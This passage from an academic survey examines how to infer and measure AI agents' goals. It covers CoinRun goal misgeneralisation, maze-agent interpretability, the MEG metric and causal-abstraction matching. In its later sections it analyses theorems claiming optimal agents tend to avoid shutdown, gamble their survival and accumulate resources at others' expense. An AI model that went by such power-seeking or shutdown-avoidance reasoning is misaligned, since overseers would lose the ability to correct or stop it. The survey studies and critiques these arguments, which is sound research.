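The last two rows describe the same path. The triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. If the analyst assumes that agents keep the same goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If she assumes that agents occasionally change goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent.

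The frame therefore has to include the analyst's prior, meaning the probabilities she assigns before seeing any behaviour, first to agents and devices, then to the possible goals and the possible devices. Orseau and colleagues discuss priors that favour short programs. They warn that a prior that also penalises slow programs might make everything look like an agent, because their calculation counts a device's computing time but not an agent's planning time. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to correct for this. An analyst who makes such an adjustment first has to judge which verdicts look wrong.

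More data does not always overcome the prior. If the possible devices include every computer program, some of them compute what an agent would do and then do it. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that interprets goals. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed that amount, however long the analyst watches.

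Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the mechanical rule "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". They are more confident about the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically would take a long list of weights, but it is easy to say that it wants to win, so there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it. However, a frozen policy like this generally fails the test that Kenton and colleagues propose.

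Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the method. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing them by a goal is no shorter than listing them. The method also relies only on what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The rock may not be the best example, because "stays where it is" is already a very simple mechanical description. The second objection is more serious for the AlphaGo network, whose mechanical description is so long that a goal will almost always seem the better description.

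The goal is the more useful description for predicting the network's moves in an ordinary game. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would still play for more territory, and anyone who expected it to try to win would predict its moves wrongly.

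## CoinRun: which outcome the trained agent was pursuing

CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents perform on levels they weren't trained on. The player starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the player gets the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

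An agent that does well at CoinRun may have learned to seek the coin or just to run right. To find out which, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

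Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent skipped it much less often, and more randomisation reduced the skipping further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid obstacles. They also show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind the agent.

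The baseline matters because Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation partly by low reward but never formally define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. A reader who didn't know how often a player gets the coin by accident might consider getting it in 59% of levels a partial success.

### Two names for one goal

Armstrong and colleagues write the two candidate goals as reward functions. "Get the coin" gives a reward of 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and "go right" gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level. In the training levels, both functions give their reward at the same moment.

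| Outcome | Possible in training | "Get the coin" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the end | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Both the coin and the end | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The coin but not the end | No | 1 | 0 |
| The end but not the coin | No | 0 | 1 |

If an analyst records only whether the agent succeeded or failed in training, "get the coin" and "go right" are the same function of that one variable, so they are one goal with two names. With separate variables for the coin and the end of the level, she can distinguish the two goals, but she still needs levels where the coin is not at the end to find out which one the agent pursued.

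"Go right" is also ambiguous, because the agent might be moving right or trying to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. However, the critic gave its highest scores to positions at the wall, and its scores were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. This also limits the single-agent description of actor-critic systems discussed earlier, because that description requires an accurate critic.

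*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) attributes such failures to feedback that is correct but consistent with several goals. In its example, an assistant learns from two past bookings in which Alice chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. She dislikes stops most, but she also dislikes high prices and night flights. The assistant correctly learns that she dislikes stops, but wrongly concludes that she likes high prices and night flights. That conclusion fits both choices, but it leads the assistant to book the worst flight available.

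Including a few levels with a moved coin in training may not rule out the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still be approximately optimal in training if levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right still gets roughly half of the randomly placed coins, so if 2% of levels have such coins, it loses only about 1% of the available reward. That small loss was evidently enough to change what the agents learned, but the theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible and doesn't establish how likely it is.

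Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the coin would then keep meeting levels where the coin is not in its usual place. They prove that a policy close to optimal by this standard cannot misgeneralise within the range of levels available for training, provided the reward is also correct in the unusual levels.

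Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm that analyzed unrewarded test levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person then chose between them, which takes one bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

### What the trained networks represent

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a related network trained on mazes with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region in that corner.

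This network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between them. They could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. They conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. If so, asking whether its goal is the cheese or the corner leaves out the context, which determines which one it pursues.

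Researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, whose activity followed the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards a location the researchers had chosen. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

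Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross. "Reach the red cross", "reach a cross" and "reach something red" are the same goal if the red cross is the only object in the maze. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs. If an agent has consistent preferences, we should be able to score each object and predict that the agent will usually choose the one with the higher score. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others.

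These agents generally responded more to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also found that an agent's first goal still affected its choices after it trained on a second. An analyst who knows only the final task therefore cannot tell which features an agent will pursue.

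### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a proposed goal by how much it helps predict what a system does. The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

To calculate it for a utility function U, an analyst considers every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve. For each level, she finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. These policies represent agents that pursue U with varying success and have no other tendencies. She then chooses the one that best predicts the observed policy π and compares its predictions with random guessing:

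$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid pa^D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here Π_U is the set of policies she found, the sum runs over all decisions, and |D| is the number of options in a decision. The score is zero if knowing the goal doesn't improve on random guessing. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log |D| over all decisions, if π is the only optimal policy for U.

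Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, this prediction scores −0.50 on average and random guessing scores −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make MEG negative for avoidance.

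The measure was tested on a windy four-by-ten grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As the agent's moves were made more random, its score on the measure fell towards zero. Another test varied the number of goal squares and calculated two scores for an optimal policy. One was for the reward the agent was given, and the other was the highest score found among utilities that a small neural network could represent.

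| Number of goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more goal squares, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for them. This explains why the middle column generally falls, despite a slight rise at the end. The best score stayed high because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better. With one goal square, the best score the search found was lower than the actual reward's score, which can happen because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best answer.

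An analyst who picked the goal with the highest score would conclude that the agent cared only about the nearest squares, even though its reward covered all four. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a similar problem about the mouse in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The mouse might want any cheese, this piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They argue that there is no general way to tell such goals apart unless someone first defines them precisely.

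### Derivation: finer outcomes never lower the best score

Let T be an outcome variable and T′ a finer one, so that the value of T′ determines the value of T. Suppose the utility can be any function of the chosen variable, and the agent's options and observations are the same for both.

Take any utility U defined on T. We can define a utility on T′ by working out T from T′ and then applying U. Every outcome gets the same utility as before, so every policy has the same expected utility and MEG is unchanged. All the goals available with T are therefore still available with T′, possibly along with new ones:

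$$\max_{U \text{ on } T} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) \;\leq\; \max_{U' \text{ on } T'} \mathrm{MEG}_{U'}(\pi).$$

This is a special case of a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues. If the decision gives no further information about T once S is known, then the best score for S is at least as high as the best score for T. The theorem also applies to CoinRun's training levels, where the agent's position determines whether it has the coin. So the best score for position is at least as high as the best score for the coin, even if the agent is pursuing the coin.

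### Derivation: recording observation and action gives every deterministic policy the maximum

If the outcome variables record what the agent observed and did, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility. We can define a utility that is 1 if the action is the one the policy prescribes for that observation and 0 otherwise, which makes the policy the only optimal one. If there are several decisions, the utility can count how many match.

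In a small example, an agent stands between two squares, and a coin is equally likely to be on the left or the right one. The agent sees the coin and steps left or right, so it has four deterministic policies. The table gives the best score for each policy, depending on which outcomes the analyst records.

| Policy | Whether it got the coin | Which side it reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
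| Always go left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Go towards the coin | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Go away from the coin | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

An agent that always runs right gets the coin half the time, as a random agent would, so a goal defined only by the coin does not help predict its moves. If the analyst records either outcome variable alone, she can distinguish running right from seeking the coin. If she records both, she can work out where the coin was and what the agent did, so every policy gets the maximum score.

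MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, saying that all deterministic policies are maximally goal-directed towards their own actions. In the example, the side the agent reaches is the same as its action, but the policy of going towards the coin scores 0 on that variable, so the outcome may need to include the observation too.

When both are recorded in a single decision, the best score for a policy that involves chance is the maximum minus the policy's randomness. An agent that follows any of the four policies 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise scores 0.19. The score then depends only on how predictable the agent is, not on what it is trying to do.

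### Trivial goals and coherence

Ng and Russell noticed a simpler version of this problem in their 2000 work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Their example was the constant zero reward discussed earlier. MEG excludes this trivial goal by giving it a score of zero, because when all policies have the same expected utility, the only policy in Π_U is the random one.

This also answers two of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections. They say that in a grid without cheese, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese because every strategy is optimal. But all behaviour there scores zero, since the goal gives no basis for predicting it. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that captures the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that the verdict depends on how one models the case. The score is again zero as long as both moves have the same utility. It can be higher only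 if the outcome also includes which way the mouse went.

Under MEG, an analyst can copy the agent's behaviour into the goal. The goal then predicts that behaviour perfectly, but the analyst could do the same for any deterministic policy, so the perfect score is not evidence of goal-directedness.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is worse if the agent may be irrational. The same behaviour could come from a rational agent with one reward, an agent that minimises the opposite reward, or an agent that follows a fixed rule and has no reward. The equal scores for seeking and avoiding the coin are a mild form of this ambiguity.

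The same issue affects the coherence argument about advanced AI. It holds that an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste resources, so capable AI systems will come to act as if they maximise expected utility, and will therefore be goal-directed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that goal-directedness does not follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

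Grace (2021) sets out the case for Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but disagrees with it. In the AI Impacts version of the essay, an agent that only twitches might care about whole histories and be getting exactly what it wants. Grace argues that the pressure to be coherent still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. This is compatible with Shah's logical point, since a pressure can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out the rest. But whether this pressure exists depends on what agents are like to begin with, which the definition of coherence does not settle.

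### Ruling out goals that merely copy behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues rule out trivial goals by choosing outcome variables, such as the squares an agent visits, that exclude the system's actions. But variables that aren't called actions can still reveal them in combination. In the two-square example, the coin and the side reached together reveal both the action and the observation. The analyst therefore also has to check what the variables reveal together, and choose them before she sees the behaviour. If she leaves out the outcome the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. This happens to the agent that always goes right if she records only the coin. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence from those variables, not as proof that the agent lacks goals.

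Another approach is to penalise complicated goals. "Go right" is a short instruction that covers every level, whereas a goal copied from arbitrary behaviour may need a separate entry for each observation. The penalty has little effect in the two-square example, where each policy needs at most two entries, but it could have a large one in CoinRun. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity alone cannot identify an agent's reward if we also don't know how rational the agent is, because the degenerate explanations are about as simple as the reasonable ones.

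Langosco and colleagues' formal definition has a similar difficulty. It uses Orseau and colleagues' method for comparing agents and devices, which requires a prior over possible goals. In a small grid, Langosco and colleagues let the goal be any accessible square or the intended target. A simulated path to the target's old position then had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a mostly random path. They acknowledge that a useful prior is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

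The most direct approach is to change the environment and see whether the proposed goal still predicts what the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this as a way to separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave it to future work. Their definition of MEG covers only the situations in which it is calculated, so "get the coin" and "go right" have the same score in CoinRun's training levels. Moving the coin separates the two goals. A goal copied from behaviour in training makes no prediction about a new observation unless the analyst has already added an entry for it. If she adds the entry after seeing the result, the goal has failed the test.

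Later measures test goals that researchers chose in advance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a given task with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. By this measure, an agent can be fully goal-directed and still do the task imperfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes the environment in controlled ways and also examines the agent's internal representations.

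Internal evidence also has limits. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that goals are not directly encoded. That conclusion is too strong to draw from the weights of such simple networks. Mini and colleagues studied activations instead, and could change where the maze agent went by editing those that tracked the cheese.

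## Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as staying alive and gathering resources, help with so many goals that most intelligent agents will probably pursue them. It is meant to predict what advanced AI agents will do without first finding out what they want. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, which belongs to an agent with one given goal, the thesis is about most goals, so assessing it requires counting them.

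In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the agent's action alone. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. When γ is 1, an optimal agent maximises its average reward per step, so only the states it ends up in matter.

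### What "most" ranges over

Suppose an agent can go left to a single end state, or right to a fork where it can choose among three end states. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there.

The theorem applies under two conditions. First, the right-hand options must contain a copy of the left-hand ones, meaning that we can turn every left-hand option into a right-hand option by swapping some states in pairs. Here, swapping the left end state with any of the other three is enough. Second, the two sets of options must share no states with any other options the agent has.

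"Most" ranges over the rearrangements of a reward function, which are all the ways of assigning the same numbers to the states. When γ is 1, the theorem guarantees that for every reward function,

$$\#\{\text{rearrangements that favour right}\} \;\geq\; \#\{\text{rearrangements that favour left}\}.$$

In the proof, swapping the rewards of the left end state and its right-hand copy turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Each rearrangement that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right.

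Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be arranged across the four end states in 24 ways. The 4 is on the left in six of them, so the other 18, or three quarters, favour right. The original theorem guarantees only that at least as many arrangements favour right as left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the share favouring right grows with the number of copies. In a toy environment where shutdown is one of four states where the agent can stay permanently, the paper proves that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the rearrangements of every reward function.

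The share is the same if an analyst draws the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best with probability 3/4. But this holds only for a patient agent. When γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and the fork is no more likely than the left end state to have the higher reward.

### Redrawing the end states

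Now suppose the three right-hand end states are three spots in one room. An analyst who treats the room as a single state and draws one reward for it finds that right is best for only half of all goals. Another analyst notices that the left end state is also a room, with five spots the agent can choose from. She counts five end states on the left and three on the right, and finds that right is best for 3/8 of all goals.

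The second analyst's split favours left only because the agent can choose its spot. If it instead lands at a random spot in the left-hand room, its expected reward is the average of five rewards, which is rarely higher than the best of three. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, going left is then best for only 15% of goals.

| Left | Right | Share of goals for which right is best |
|---|---|---|
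| One end state | Choice of three | 3/4 |
| One end state | One end state | 1/2 |
| Choice of five | Choice of three | 3/8 |
| Five, picked by chance | Choice of three | 0.85 (uniform rewards) |

Turner and colleagues' measure of power changes in the same way. They define a state's power, roughly, as how well an optimal agent can do from that state, averaged over goals. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the fork has a power of 3/4 and the left end state has a power of 1/2. After the merge, both have a power of 1/2.

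The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described a similar problem in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. Choosing the chord's two ends at random on the circle gives 1/3. Choosing its midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing the midpoint at random within the circle gives 1/4. Each method treats different possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no definite answer until someone picks a method. Questions about how likely "a random goal" is to have some property also depend on how the goal is chosen.

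The first analyst got 1/2 because she drew a new reward for the merged room from the distribution she had used for a single spot. If she had given the room the best of its three original rewards, right would still have won for 3/4 of goals, so the merge alone doesn't change the answer. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count every rearrangement equally, although some may be more likely in practice.

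### Whether the agent's design fixes the states

The forum user ofer objected that power, as Turner measures it, depends on arbitrary choices about what counts as a state. Suppose a student describes everything she does in a blog that nobody reads, and an analyst includes the blog in the state. Different courses of action then never lead to the same state, and ofer argued that every state therefore has equal power.

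Turner replied in a post titled *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, later renamed *MDPs are not subjective*. The post argues that engineers decide what a program's states are when they build it to take in game screens and output moves. On this view, splitting the "game over" screen that appears when a ghost kills Pac-Man into 5 googolplex different end states would misdescribe what the program receives. Turner concedes that if the program did receive that many, optimal policies would tend to get Pac-Man killed at once.

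This answer stops analysts from inventing states, but it doesn't always settle how many there are, because the states an agent receives depend on where the analyst draws the agent's boundary, as in Jiang's example of the shrunken screen images. The case in Ofer's blog is also realistic, since an AI agent built on a language model often has a record of its earlier actions in its context, so its design distinguishes histories that lead to the same place.

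An agent's design determines which states it can tell apart, but not which of those differences matter to its goals. The CoinRun agent could see coins, for example, but its critic's scores hardly depended on them. If training often produces agents that ignore differences they can detect, a count that gives every distinguishable image its own independent reward will mostly include goals that training is unlikely to produce.

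The count can also leave out goals that matter. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) models an agent's own perspective as a coarser division of events than an outside observer's. An agent might want a hospital to stay open after someone has switched the agent off. It will never observe whether this happens, so no reward function defined on its observations can express the goal.

### When merging states is safe

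Bisimulation, a concept from computer science, gives an exact condition for merging states. Two states may go in the same group if they have the same reward and each action gives them the same probability of moving into each group. The merged process then has the same optimal values as the original, and an optimal policy for it is also optimal in the original.

Suppose the left end state has a reward of 0.5 and each of the three right-hand end states has a reward of 0.8. Merging the right-hand states is safe, and going right is best both before and after the merge. If we swap the rewards of the left end state and one right-hand state, the right-hand states no longer have equal rewards, and merging them is no longer safe. A claim about most goals would need a merge that is safe for every reward function, but none exists, because for any two states some reward function gives one a reward of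 1 and the other 0.

An analyst who merges the three states anyway limits her claim to goals for which all three are equally good. Right is best for half of those goals and for three quarters of the larger set, so the two figures measure different things.

Merging states can still preserve something useful when it isn't exact. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) groups states by what causes one chosen property. Its main example is an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The full model has 93 states on a three-by-three grid and about 8,200 on a ten-by-ten grid. The passenger's status doesn't affect whether the battery runs out, so an analyst who cares only about the battery can ignore it. But the merged model is then no use for a goal that involves the passenger.

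Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways of building the smaller model. The first averages the behaviour of the merged states. They prove that its result can be higher or lower than the true value, so it gives no guarantee. The second keeps the full range of transition probabilities, and the third lets an imaginary opponent choose which of the merged states the agent is really in. Both give a best-case and a worst-case value, and the true value always lies between them. In experiments on several standard problems, small models built this way led to nearly optimal policies.

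Their proofs concern the probability of reaching a target, so we can treat each reward in our example as such a probability. After the merge, going right is worth at least the lowest of the three rewards and at most the highest. The left reward is below all three for a quarter of goals and above all three for another quarter. For the remaining half, it falls in between, and the merged model doesn't determine which direction is better. So we can conclude only that right is best for between 1/4 and 3/4 of goals. The true share is 3/4, the top of the range, because the agent can pick its end state.

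### From random goals to real agents

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were random. In any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. This is consistent with the figure of 3/4. Sia has four plans in our example, and any two of them are equally likely to be the better one, but three of the four begin by going right.

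Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that allow more choices later. The first bias can be slight. In an example with three acts, she has a 38% chance of picking the one that leaves least to chance and a 29% chance of picking the one that leaves most. The second is open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

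A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so, other things being equal, Sia will probably play. Killing all humans might also leave her with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her.

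Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the theorem to reach the opposite of its usual conclusion. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep. Once inside, the agent can move freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option available elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

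Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the result, designers have an easy alternative to shutdown. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to whether an agent would resist shutdown. The theorem still holds, since an agent with an unrelated reward for each Dreamland state would have good reason to go in and look for the best one. But it is doubtful that real agents have goals like that.

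Thorstad makes the same point about a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street. The person could also rob, blackmail or murder her, and most rearrangements of the person's values favour one of these crimes. But adding more crimes to the list hardly makes a decent person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. We can't learn how often designers will fail by counting rearrangements, because that depends on training.

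### What resources add

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that doesn't depend on the number of states. Tarsney compares the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can bring about from different positions. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, it serves every goal at least as well and some goals better. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries improve on the old ones in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney excludes only the trivial goal of rating all outcomes equally.

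Resources such as money, energy and computing power can expand an agent's options in this way, because an agent with more of them can usually do whatever it could have done with less. It may even take risks to get them. Suppose extra computing power would raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, but trying and failing to get it would mean certain failure at everything else. The agent should try if its chance of getting the computing power is above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

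This conclusion depends on what resources let an agent do, so it still holds when an analyst merges outcomes. If an agent can achieve everything from one position that it can from another, describing the outcomes more coarsely doesn't change that. But splitting outcomes can undermine the conclusion. Tarsney argues that survival expands an agent's options because a surviving agent can do nothing and leave the world as its death would have left it. If the analyst distinguishes an idle agent from a dead one, though, surviving no longer lets the agent reach every outcome that dying would, and an agent that wants to be dead has no reason to survive. So the argument also assumes that the agent doesn't care about such differences.

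The result becomes weaker if we allow swaps between outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. Tarsney proves that the agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always more likely. In one example, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with A and B swapped. The agent prefers both lower lotteries to the upper one if it prefers B to A, and the upper one to both if it prefers A to B, so the extra option doesn't change how likely it is to go down.

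Even when resources would clearly be useful, it may not be worth trying to get them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people have good reason not to spend their lives trying to become one. An agent can also gain resources without making anyone else worse off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad replies that power, as they define it, is only an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, which could include helping people. Whether humans lose out depends on facts such as how scarce the resources are and what the agent does with them.

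Tarsney also proves that no measure of power that random agents tend to pursue can rank every pair of options. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and predicting what an agent will do then requires knowing something about its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every lottery available from any other position. This holds however an analyst divides up the outcomes, unless the analyst also counts how the agent got its power as part of the outcome.

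## Matching neural networks to algorithms: when every match succeeds

Counting possible goals cannot show which goal a particular network has, so some researchers look inside the network. If a network solves a maze by working out where the cheese is and then heading there, some part of it should represent the cheese's position. Changing that part should change where the network goes, as the two-step algorithm predicts. To test this, researchers treat the algorithm as a coarse causal model of the network and check whether the two agree under interventions.

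A standard example is a puzzle that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The solver is given two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither, and no if they are equal in only one. An obvious algorithm compares the items in the first pair, compares those in the second, and then checks whether the two results agree. A network that always answers correctly may or may not work this way.

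### Swapping part of the internal state

The test uses two inputs, called the base and the source. For example, the base could be A A B C, where only the first pair matches, and the source could be D E F F, where only the second does. The right answer is "no" for both. If the algorithm runs on the base but the result of its first comparison is replaced with the one from the source, neither pair counts as a match, so the algorithm answers "yes".

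Researchers make the corresponding swap inside the network and check whether the network also answers "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Making the swap requires knowing which part of the network holds the first comparison. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network in which this is easy. The items are numbers. One neuron holds the first number minus the second, and its neighbour holds the second minus the first. Negative results are replaced by zero in both. If the numbers are equal, both neurons are at zero, and otherwise exactly one is positive. These two neurons therefore hold the comparison, and the swap can be made by replacing their values.

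Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Let L be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and define R the same way for the second pair. Suppose one neuron holds L + R and another holds L − R. Swapping the value of either neuron alone would disturb both comparisons. But half the sum of the two neurons is L, and half their difference is R, so a researcher can convert the activations into L and R, swap L, and convert them back.

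A conversion like this is called an alignment map, written φ, and it has to be reversible. If φ turns the activations into a part V, which stands for the variable being tested, and a remainder W, then the network continues its run on the base from the activations

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(V_{\text{source}},\, W_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Distributed alignment search finds the map by training it. Researchers choose how many coordinates will stand for each variable and run many swaps. They use gradient descent to adjust the map, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. They then measure how often the answers agree on swaps they did not use in training.

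The original version of the method allowed only rotations of the activations, and rotations are a kind of linear map. Geiger and colleagues recount that its developers could not find groups of neurons that held the two comparisons in a trained network until they rotated one of its layers. The developers concluded that the network had learned the obvious algorithm.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

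- It is possible to list all the inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would make the network give it.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
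- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a network trained on the equality puzzle and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail for language models in theory but seems to hold in practice.

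The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the inputs can be listed, we can number them. The map converts the activations for input 17 into coordinates that each identify input 17, such as (17, 17, 17). One coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, and we can compute the variable's value from it because it identifies the whole input.

Replacing that coordinate with the one from input 42 gives (42, 17, 17), which never occurs in an ordinary run. From this combination we can tell which two inputs were involved and which coordinate was replaced, and so what the algorithm would answer. We can still map the combination back to any activations that ordinary runs don't use, so we choose some that make the network give the algorithm's answer. We can't run out of them, because each answer has a continuous region of activations that lead to it, while the possible swaps can be listed.

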